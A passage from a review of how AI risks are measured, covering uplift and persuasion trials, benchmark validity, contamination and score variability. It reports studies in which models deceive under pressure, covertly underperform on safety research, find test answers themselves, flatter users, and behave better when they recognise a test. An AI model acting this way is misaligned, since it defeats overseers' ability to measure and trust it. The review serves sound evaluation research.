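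Partial progress shows the same pattern. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The 1.42 figure is probably the most useful single estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose this analysis only after low completion rates had left their planned one with little statistical power.

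The models had only a small effect in the trial, although they had outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks. One possible explanation is that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The models also often made mistakes in the DNA analysis task, and two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

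The trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one continuous project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. But a real attacker could also study at home and continue past eight weeks, which participants could not. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what a typical novice could do in the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about the few novices who might succeed, because its main result is based on nine people.

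### RAND's suggestions for better trials

*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, offers suggestions on how to design, implement, run and document both uplift studies and benchmarks for general-purpose AI (GPAI). It is partly for developers who have to evaluate their models under the EU's AI Act. The interviews by Paskov and colleagues, a team led from RAND, add practical advice from people who have run trials.

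Much of the advice concerns the comparison. Researchers should state which tools the AI is replacing and choose a control condition that fits the decision at hand. They should measure participants' skill with AI, then balance the groups on it or train everyone. To limit cheating, they can hand out locked-down laptops, keep the groups apart, and let people admit at the end, without penalty, to breaking the rules. Hong and colleagues took several of these precautions. In their exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

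The interviewees also want developers to keep a fixed version of the model available for the whole study. One, working on a cybersecurity trial, saw a model start refusing more requests after an update and could no longer get the earlier version. Others suggest shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the cost and make studies easier to compare. Paskov and colleagues warn, however, that researchers may then settle for what is easy to measure. A cheaper option is to use a product's staged release as a natural experiment, comparing people who get a model early with similar people who get it later.

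All of this advice comes from experience, and Paskov and colleagues did not test whether studies that follow it predict real outcomes better. Outsiders would struggle to check who follows it, because three of the 16 studies were not expected to be published and developers' reports often omit basic facts such as how long participants had.

### Persuasion in a paid conversation and in ordinary use

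Persuasion trials have an advantage over biology trials because researchers can measure the outcome itself, such as whether people change their minds or give money. Two large sets of experiments from 2026 reached very different estimates of how much AI changes minds, mainly because they put people in different settings.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people to discuss British policy issues by text with either an AI or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points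 more than the debaters did.

In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage over the debaters depended on the length and speed of its replies. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while they wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers detected no effect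 on a new decision to donate.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary assistant, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

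The single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of covert argument by 0.034, about a tenth as much. On a yes-or-no question about a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted answers by 21 percentage points and the covert argument by 1 point. The 1-point estimate has a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could be zero.

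Part of the tenfold gap arose because two in five people in the covert group never encountered the covert argument, even though the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and, partway through, added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who encountered the argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people the argument reached. Limited reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the gap.

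The remaining factor of five has other causes. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Velez and colleagues also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while weeks could pass between a covert mention and the final survey. Effects faded quickly in the British experiments, so the open conversation's lead would probably have shrunk with time.

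The right estimate for a risk model depends on the threat. A swindler who keeps a victim talking is closer to the paid conversation, and a company that secretly alters its chatbot is closer to the covert one. Such a company might have a larger effect if it trained its model to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not do. But they chose a subject on which people's views should be fairly easy to change. They expect smaller effects in a prominent election, though they add that even a small shift could matter if the election is close.

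### What usage records can show

To judge how often a chatbot could influence an election, Velez and colleagues also needed to know how often people discuss elections with chatbots. They used Anthropic's finding that about 0.51% of American conversations with its Claude models in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Only the developer can produce such a figure, and outsiders generally cannot check how it sorted the conversations or use the same data to answer other questions.

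The same behaviour can look more or less common depending on whether it is counted per message or per user. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.03% of messages and among 0.15% of weekly users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks. With a billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people. Neither percentage shows how many people were harmed, because logs record what people typed, not what happened to them afterwards.

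Usage records alone also rarely show causes. Some studies find more signs of emotional dependence among heavy users. Heavy use may make people dependent, or loneliness may be a confounder, leading people both to use chatbots heavily and to become attached to them. A randomised trial can separate the two explanations.

### Incident databases and public posts

Incident databases collect individual cases of harm, typically from news stories and submissions by the public. They can prove that a kind of harm happens, and their details can help investigators learn how it came about. They are a poor measure of how common the harm is, because they don't include how much AI is used or what share of cases go unreported. Suppose a database records 100 cases one year and 200 the next, while use of AI triples. The number of recorded cases per user has fallen by a third. If journalists also became twice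 as likely to report each case, the true rate has fallen by two thirds. Less visible harms, such as growing dependence, are also less likely to make the news than a death or a lawsuit.

Public posts are more plentiful, and outsiders can read them without a developer's permission. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts made between December 2022 and November 2025 on the largest online forum about ChatGPT. They used software to find recurring topics and tracked how often each appeared. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it began to rise soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024.

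To test how early someone could have noticed, Dai and colleagues ran a monitoring program on the old posts as if they were arriving live. The program compared how often a topic came up with its past level and raised an alert once the evidence of growth was strong enough, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 10%. For posts about therapy, the earliest alert came on 29 October 2024. GPT-4o's behaviour was not widely discussed in public until April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew the version that flattered users.

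This is good evidence that the signal was there, but it is weaker evidence that anyone would have acted on it. The researchers knew which topic to look for. A program using the list of topics from early 2023 raised no alert about therapy, because its description of the topic was too crude. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, but people might not have seen them as a warning.

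Forum posts also reflect what people find worth posting. Posts about programming declined over the three years, most likely because programming with ChatGPT had become ordinary or people had moved to specialist forums. The forum is on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. Dai and colleagues do not formally claim that GPT-4o caused the rise in emotional posts, because OpenAI introduced other features, such as memory and a new voice mode, around the same time.

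Posts can still show how much something matters to people, which message counts miss. In an industry report, companionship and other social or emotional topics made up only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the complaints on the forum (406 of 1,332) involved emotional engagement. Dai and colleagues see this gap as some evidence of how large the impact is. Part of the gap must exist because upset people are more likely to post, so the 30.5% is no better than the 1.9% as an estimate of how many users are affected.

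### NIST's tests at three levels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to close some of the gap between laboratory tests and real use. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's AI centre, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that people often neglect evaluation after release, and list as an open question how well earlier tests predict what happens after release. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document*, its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tests the same application in three ways: model testing, to confirm what the application can do; red teaming, in which people try to make it misbehave; and field testing, to see what happens in regular use.

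*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were deliberately harmless. An application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around a person's diet, or plan a trip. Plot spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information that a system should withhold. Annotators examined 508 dialogues, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the results into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk.

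NIST (2025) published these example scores for three of the applications:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The rows are not comparable with one another because each covers a different application doing a different task. Within a row, the type of test makes a large difference. Application A showed almost no problems in model testing, but people found more. Application C did worst on the fixed prompts and best with ordinary testers. There were only eight of those prompts, and one asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which few people would request. Only the red-teaming and field scores include the testers' own opinions, so the scoring method changes along with the setting.

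The pilot shows that such a comparison is feasible, but it did not measure harm. Field testers followed instructions on an assigned task and then said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Nobody checked whether they did, or whether an unsuitable recipe made anyone ill. The annotators also had trouble with some basic judgements. In one set of 741 decisions, they could not tell 111 times whether an application had broken its rules. NIST plans to add estimates of measurement uncertainty, and in September 2026 it published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

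### Trials take months while models change

The laboratory trial of novices ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. For most of the eight weeks, the best models available to participants were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models. By July 2026, OpenAI had released the GPT-5.6 family, which SecureBio found highly capable in biology. Testing those models in the same way would require new participants and another two months in the laboratory.

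Some trials are faster. Velez and colleagues enrolled their first participants in June 2026 and published in November, but five months is still a long time for a developer deciding whether to release a model. People's skill with AI also changes. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that researchers often fail to distinguish how well people perform with a model now from how well they would perform after a few years of practice. A trial before release can measure only current performance, though the decision to release depends partly on how well people would perform later.

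Some old results stay useful longer than others. If the models of mid-2025 helped novices grow cells, later models probably help at least as much. But the trial's upper limit of about 2.6 on the effect for a typical task applies only to the models and users of that summer, so a developer cannot use it to show that a newer model is safe.

Developers could run smaller trials more often and compare each new model with the previous one, but these trials can miss a large cumulative change. Suppose each of five successive models makes novices 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before. A trial with a hundred or so participants could easily miss each increase, though together they would make success 3.7 times as likely. To detect the total, researchers need a control group without AI, which gets harder to arrange as companies build AI into search engines and other everyday tools.

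## Do the tests measure what they claim to measure?

Trials with human participants take months, so developers rely mostly on tests they can run quickly on the model alone. How well such a test supports a claim about safety depends on decisions people make before they run it. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) divides measurement into four levels: a loose everyday concept, an explicit definition of it, an instrument such as a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the measurements themselves. The paper argues that AI researchers tend to go straight from the everyday concept to the instrument. Once the measurements are in, someone still has to turn them into a claim. Deceptiveness is a useful example of these steps because people worry about it a great deal and disagree about what it is.

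### From the word "deceptive" to a score

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) gives three possible explanations. The model may have lacked the facts and produced a plausible sentence. It may have learned in training that people reward agreement, and this user seemed to believe in the supplement. Or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged.

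Shi and colleagues count all three as deception, which they define as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses a narrower definition that requires the model to misrepresent the situation in pursuit of a goal. A model that often invents citations, but never to achieve anything, would be very deceptive by Shi and colleagues' definition and not deceptive at all by *DecepEval*'s.

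The choice of tasks narrows the concept further. People can mislead by stating falsehoods, leaving things out, or framing true statements misleadingly. Of the 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, all tested for false statements, nine tested for omissions, and only three touched on misleading framing. Omissions are hard to test for because someone has to specify what the model should have said. A model that never stated a falsehood but routinely left out bad news could do well on most of these benchmarks.

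DecepEval has 1,532 pairs of tasks in 28 professional settings. In some tasks, a tool returns an error and the agent has to report what happened. In others, the agent writes code that must pass tests, or works on a long project in which new facts make earlier reports wrong. Each pair has a neutral version and a version with an inducement: pressure, a reward, weak checking or a conflict between goals. The table gives the share of runs that counted as deceptive for four of the nine models, first without an inducement and then with one.

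| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% → 36.8% | 1.6% → 31.7% | 1.5% → 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% → 36.0% | 20.4% → 64.4% | 58.3% → 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8% → 80.6% | 4.3% → 21.9% | 21.7% → 99.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% → 54.8% | 4.9% → 40.1% | 3.1% → 99.6% |

This design has good internal validity. Both versions of a task contain the same facts, so a model that merely makes mistakes should make about as many in each. The increases are therefore fairly strong evidence that the inducements changed the models' behaviour.

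It is less clear that the changed behaviour is deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models readily play roles, and researchers disagree about whether playing a deceptive character counts as deception. An agent that reads that its editor may replace it after a missed deadline might treat the scenario as fiction and continue the story. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a measure may have good construct validity under one condition but not another. False reports in the neutral version of a task may therefore not measure the same thing as false reports in the version with an inducement.

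Xu and colleagues used another language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to score the runs. On a sample of 100 runs, it agreed with the combined view of five human volunteers 97% of the time. A 3% error rate hardly matters when the measured rate is 80%, but a few misjudged runs could account for much of a measured rate of 1.5%. Errors may also be more common for some models than for others. In DecepEval, three of the nine models tested came from the same company as the judge. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a benchmark of deception in software work, lists bias in its own model judge as a threat to validity, even though that judge agreed with humans 92% to 96% of the time.

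The last step is to draw a claim from the results. On long projects, Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest rate of misreporting its progress among the nine models without an inducement, and the highest with one. Someone could use the same benchmark to call it one of the most honest models or the least honest. The evidence supports only a claim that includes the conditions, for instance that Grok 4.5 rarely misreported its progress in these tasks without an inducement but almost always did when the researchers added one.

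Claims about behaviour outside the test need external validity, and deception research has little of it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 influential studies of models released up to mid-2025. Because some studies covered several properties, there were 25 assessments, seven of them about strategic deception. Six of the seven found evidence that models deceive and one found evidence against it. None of the 25 got the top rating for external validity. Most of the deception studies told the model to pursue a deceptive goal or strongly nudged it towards one. Uuk and colleagues add that high external validity may be impossible to achieve for the most dangerous behaviours, because nobody could responsibly test them under real conditions.

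### Common faults in 445 benchmarks

Deception is an unusually difficult concept, but tests of simpler things have similar faults. The largest review of the problem, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), covers 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The search began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out all but 522, and a team of 29 experts made the final selection. Each paper was coded by one expert, who answered a standard set of questions about the benchmark's purpose, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers drew from it.

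Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of concepts that people define differently, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their questions only from easily available data. Relying on such data can distort results. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it may not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Only 16% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

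The review's percentages are approximate because its coding was moderately reliable. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out the tests that developers build and run privately, which matter a great deal for decisions about release. Outsiders mostly cannot tell whether those tests are better or worse than the ones it covers.

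### Fitting the claim to the evidence

Sorting tests into valid and invalid ones isn't very useful if almost every test has some fault. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that validity belongs to the claim someone makes from a test, so the same score can support one claim and not another. The paper separates criteria, which people can measure directly, from constructs, which they cannot. Accuracy on the algebra questions in a particular textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the testers measured.

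Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get only 65% of them right. In a guide for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), the same researchers judge three possible claims about a high-scoring model. The benchmark mostly supports the claim that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The claim that it can answer such questions across specialised sciences needs more evidence, including other subjects and open-ended questions. The benchmark gives little support to the claim that the model can reason at graduate level.

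Salaudeen and colleagues add three kinds of validity to construct and external validity. A test has content validity if it covers everything relevant. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the test, such as whether developers start training models to pass it. A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an established standard or predict a later outcome, which can make it useful even if its construct is vague. For example, if scores on olympiad problems reliably predicted scores on textbook algebra, people could use them to make that prediction without agreeing on what mathematical reasoning is.

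For deception, the equivalent would be to check whether models that do badly on DecepEval also mislead people more often in real use. There is no accepted measure of how often models mislead people in real use, so Uuk and colleagues left criterion validity out of their ratings.

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, want researchers to build that link between tests and outcomes. They draw three lessons from other industries. The first is that tests should track real-world risk, with monitoring after release to catch what they miss. Reports of side effects revealed a risk of heart inflammation from Covid vaccines, and health authorities changed the recommended dosage for boys and young men. The second is to keep revising what the tests measure. Regulators first blamed car deaths on drivers, then began to assess how well cars protected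 the people inside, and later included pedestrians and cyclists. The third is to pay for institutions that can do this work. Running one suite of benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones.

The case for feedback from real use is strong, and such feedback was rare at the time. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system. The comparison with cars and vaccines is weaker on timing, because those products stay much the same for years, whereas a developer may replace an AI model before anyone has collected enough data on its effects to correct the tests.

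### Contamination, saturation and under-elicitation

Even a well-designed test can stop measuring the intended skill as models change. One cause is contamination, which happens when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. Suppose a model can answer half of all questions of some kind, and 40 of the 200 questions in a test have leaked. If it has memorised those 40 and gets half of the other 160 right, it scores 120 out of 200, or 60%, and the extra 10 percentage points come from memorisation.

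Developers can include test questions in a model's training data without meaning to, since they train on huge amounts of text from the internet. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems. Researchers wrote a new set of similar problems, and models did significantly worse on them, probably because the originals had leaked. Keeping some questions secret allows testers to repeat this check. An agent can also look for answers during a test, and answers it finds this way are not evidence of the skill being tested. In 2026, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking a test and obtained the answers itself.

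Saturation happens when scores get so close to the top of the scale that a test can no longer separate one model from another. It is a particular problem when a developer uses low scores to rule out danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes this problem with a threshold for AI research, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had planned to rule this out if the model scored below certain levels, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic relied instead mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought Opus 4.6 could do the job. The employees may well have been right, but 16 opinions from inside the company are weaker evidence than a test the model clearly fails. Anthropic acknowledged that the judgement was subjective and wrote a report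 on the risk of sabotage, to the standard it would require if the model had crossed the threshold.

Propensity tests can saturate too. On DecepEval's long projects, five of the nine models had deception rates of 94% or more with an inducement. The benchmark is therefore little help in identifying the worst of the five, and it could not show whether a later version of one of them had become more deceptive.

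Under-elicitation lowers scores, whereas contamination raises them. It happens when testers fail to bring out what a model can do, which may be because they use poor prompts, leave out useful tools or give it too few attempts. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but someone who tries 50 times has a 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92% chance of at least one success. An attacker needs only one success if it is easy to recognise. A model can also score low because it holds back. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

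To reduce the risk of underestimating Opus 4.6's capabilities, Anthropic tested several versions from different stages of training, including some without safety training, and used the highest score from any of them. This is sensible when the purpose is to rule out a danger, but the result no longer describes the model that customers use.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI wrote the following month that the results of its standard tests had generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version while others keep the old one, the users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release. None of the tests it used to decide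 on releases specifically measured flattery.

The existing tests may have measured what they were supposed to measure, but as a set they failed on content validity because they did not cover the harm. The A/B tests had a construct validity problem because OpenAI treated users' approval as a sign that the update was good for them. People often like flattery, so a more flattering model could win more approval while giving worse advice.

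OpenAI could add a test for flattery afterwards only because it then knew what to look for. The testers' vague unease was the best warning it had. It is hard to base a release decision on such impressions, since testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine. Still, a developer could treat them as a reason to delay a release and investigate, even when every score is good.

### When a model recognises the test

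The tests of GPT-4o missed a behaviour that nobody was looking for. Testers can also miss a behaviour they are looking for when the model acts differently during a test. This is an observer effect, as when a voltmeter draws down the battery it is connected to. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test.

Models can often distinguish tests from real tasks, an ability called evaluation awareness. The Decoder reports a study in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 out of 1 at this when working as an agent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six smaller models whose weights are public. In all six, a simple statistical classifier could detect whether the model was being tested, with a best score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. In one family of models, the signal was present before the developers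 trained the model to act as an assistant, so evaluation awareness doesn't seem to be just a side effect of safety training.

A model's awareness of being tested matters for measurement only if it changes the model's behaviour. The clearest evidence that it does comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the researchers edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model writes out before it acts. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test of o3 would thus have understated its rate of covert actions, by a factor of almost two in the first comparison. These results come from one model and one set of scenarios, so testers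 cannot use that factor to correct other results.

Evaluators also cannot simply discard the runs in which a model mentions a test, because it may recognise one without writing anything about it. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned being in a test in only 0.8%. A fall in mentions may also be misleading. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), mentions should peak when models can notice a test but cannot yet avoid mentioning it. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor did, yet Anthropic concluded that it could often recognise them.

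Apollo Research tested Opus 4.6 before its release and found no severe misbehaviour, but the model often wrote that it was probably in a test. In a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo said it did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment or misalignment without substantial further work. Its finding of no severe misbehaviour is therefore almost no evidence that the model is safe. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness.

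Some testers measure a model's awareness of being tested alongside the behaviour of interest, so that readers can judge how far to trust the result. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and measured how often they sabotaged safety research and whether they could distinguish a test from real use. Developers can also study real use directly. Anthropic drew on evidence from trial use of Opus 4.6 by its staff and outside volunteers, although serious misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in a short trial.

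A more technical approach is to suppress the internal signals associated with being in a test and see whether behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. This method raises a problem of internal validity, because interfering with a model's internal activity may change its behaviour for other reasons. Researchers can check for this by comparing the results with those of unrelated changes of the same size. Apollo Research wants outside testers to run such experiments too, which would require white-box access. It also argues that testers without that access should assume test awareness is always present and materially affects their results. That assumption goes beyond the evidence, but it is a reasonable precaution when a test is meant to show that a model is safe.

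### What imperfect tests are still good for

Safety tests can be useful despite these flaws, because people rarely need a test to be perfect. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high still shows which of two people is heavier and whether someone is gaining weight. An imperfect AI test can likewise rank models, track a trend or give early warning of a danger. Salaudeen and colleagues note that when a new training method improves scores on several benchmarks, it tends to help on new tasks too, so the benchmarks have some predictive value.

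A test with a systematic error can still rank models correctly, but only if the error is about the same for every model, as with a bathroom scale that adds two kilos to everyone. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that giving two AI systems the same test does not by itself make the comparison valid. In DecepEval's tests with an inducement, DeepSeek V4-Pro was far more deceptive than Claude Opus 5 in tool use but far less deceptive in coding, so a benchmark with only one kind of task would have produced a misleading ranking. A ranking deserves trust when it stays the same across tasks and conditions and the gaps between models are larger than the random variation in scores.

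A measured trend is reliable only if the measurement error stays constant over time. Contamination can make progress look faster than it is, saturation can hide progress, and better elicitation can be mistaken for a better model. Growing evaluation awareness is a worse problem for safety trends, because a model that misbehaves less in tests with each new version may only be getting better at recognizing tests. This affects capability trends less, such as the length of the tasks that models can complete, as long as models have no reason to underperform deliberately.

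The reply is most convincing when tests are used for early warning. If a model deceives its testers in an artificial scenario, they learn that it can deceive, even if they cannot tell how often it would in ordinary use. Some alarms will be false, but missing a real danger is usually much worse than investigating a false alarm. Uuk and colleagues similarly treat the weak evidence they reviewed as a reason to look for better evidence, not to dismiss the risk.

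A warning from an imperfect test is worth investigating, but a clean result is reassuring only if the test would probably have detected a problem. Testers can check this by deliberately training a model to misbehave and seeing whether the test detects it. Without such a check, a developer should not treat a clean result as evidence that its model is safe to release.

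## Why do repeated evaluations give different results?

A test rarely gives exactly the same score twice, even if it measures the right thing. In autumn 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The American institute got a score of 96.4% and the Singaporean one 89.9%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), both had shown the model the same eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

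The institutes found the cause by sharing their code and reading one another's logs. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their programs extracted the final number from its text in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The original gap was unrelated to the model's mathematical ability, which nobody could have known from the two scores alone.

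### The main sources of variation

The network has since run two larger exercises, again mainly to learn about methods. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested how two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, responded to harmful requests in ten languages. A third model graded the answers, then people who knew the languages graded them too.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a two-part test of AI agents in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. In one part, two agents each faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks gave them opportunities to assist fraud or leak private information. In the other part, testers gave two models, Model E and Model F, hacking puzzles from Cybench (40 tasks) and InterCode (79 tasks). The models attempted each task ten times under standard settings, and the testers then changed one setting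 at a time.

Outside the network, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on every task (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). These studies and some basic statistics are enough to estimate roughly how much variation most sources cause.

| Source of variation | Size |
|---|---|
| Choice of test questions | About ±5.5 percentage points for a score of 80% on 200 questions |
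| Random sampling of outputs | Over ten attempts, Models E and F each had mixed results on about half of the InterCode tasks (Seah and colleagues) |
| Rounding differences in the server | No separate figure, but results varied even with random sampling turned off (Rabanser and colleagues) |
| Prompt wording | Over 9 points between institutes on a reading test (International Network of AI Safety Institutes) |
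| Agent software and tools | No significant effect from removing one tool, but one wrong file name made 4 attempts in 10 fail (Seah and colleagues) |
| Computing budget | Almost no gain from doubling an already large budget (Seah and colleagues) |
| Grader | A model and humans disagreed on up to 18.9% of chatbot answers (Vij and colleagues) and up to 41% of agent runs (Seah and colleagues) |
| Unannounced changes to the model | No general figure, because outsiders can rarely test the old and new versions side by side |

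These figures come from different models and tests, so they do not show which source matters most in general.

### The choice of questions

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. A different set of equally suitable questions would give a somewhat different score. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

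√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.028

for a score of 80% on 200 questions, or 2.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 5.5 points, from 74.5% to 85.5%. To halve the interval, testers need four times as many questions. Keller and colleagues note that some people still present benchmark results without any error bars.

Testers can also ask each question several times. Suppose a model always gets 136 of the 200 questions right, always gets 16 wrong, and gets each of the other 48 right half the time. Its expected score is 80%. The variance of a single answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and it has two parts. Differences between questions contribute 0.10, because the model finds some questions harder than others. The remaining 0.06 comes from the model's inconsistency on the 48 questions. With K runs per question, the standard error is

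√((0.10 + 0.06/K)/200).

With 200 questions, the standard error is 2.8 points after one run and 2.4 after five. More runs could not bring it below 2.2, because repeating the same questions provides no information about the questions that the benchmark left out. Asking 1,000 different questions once each would produce as many answers as five runs of 200, but would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points.

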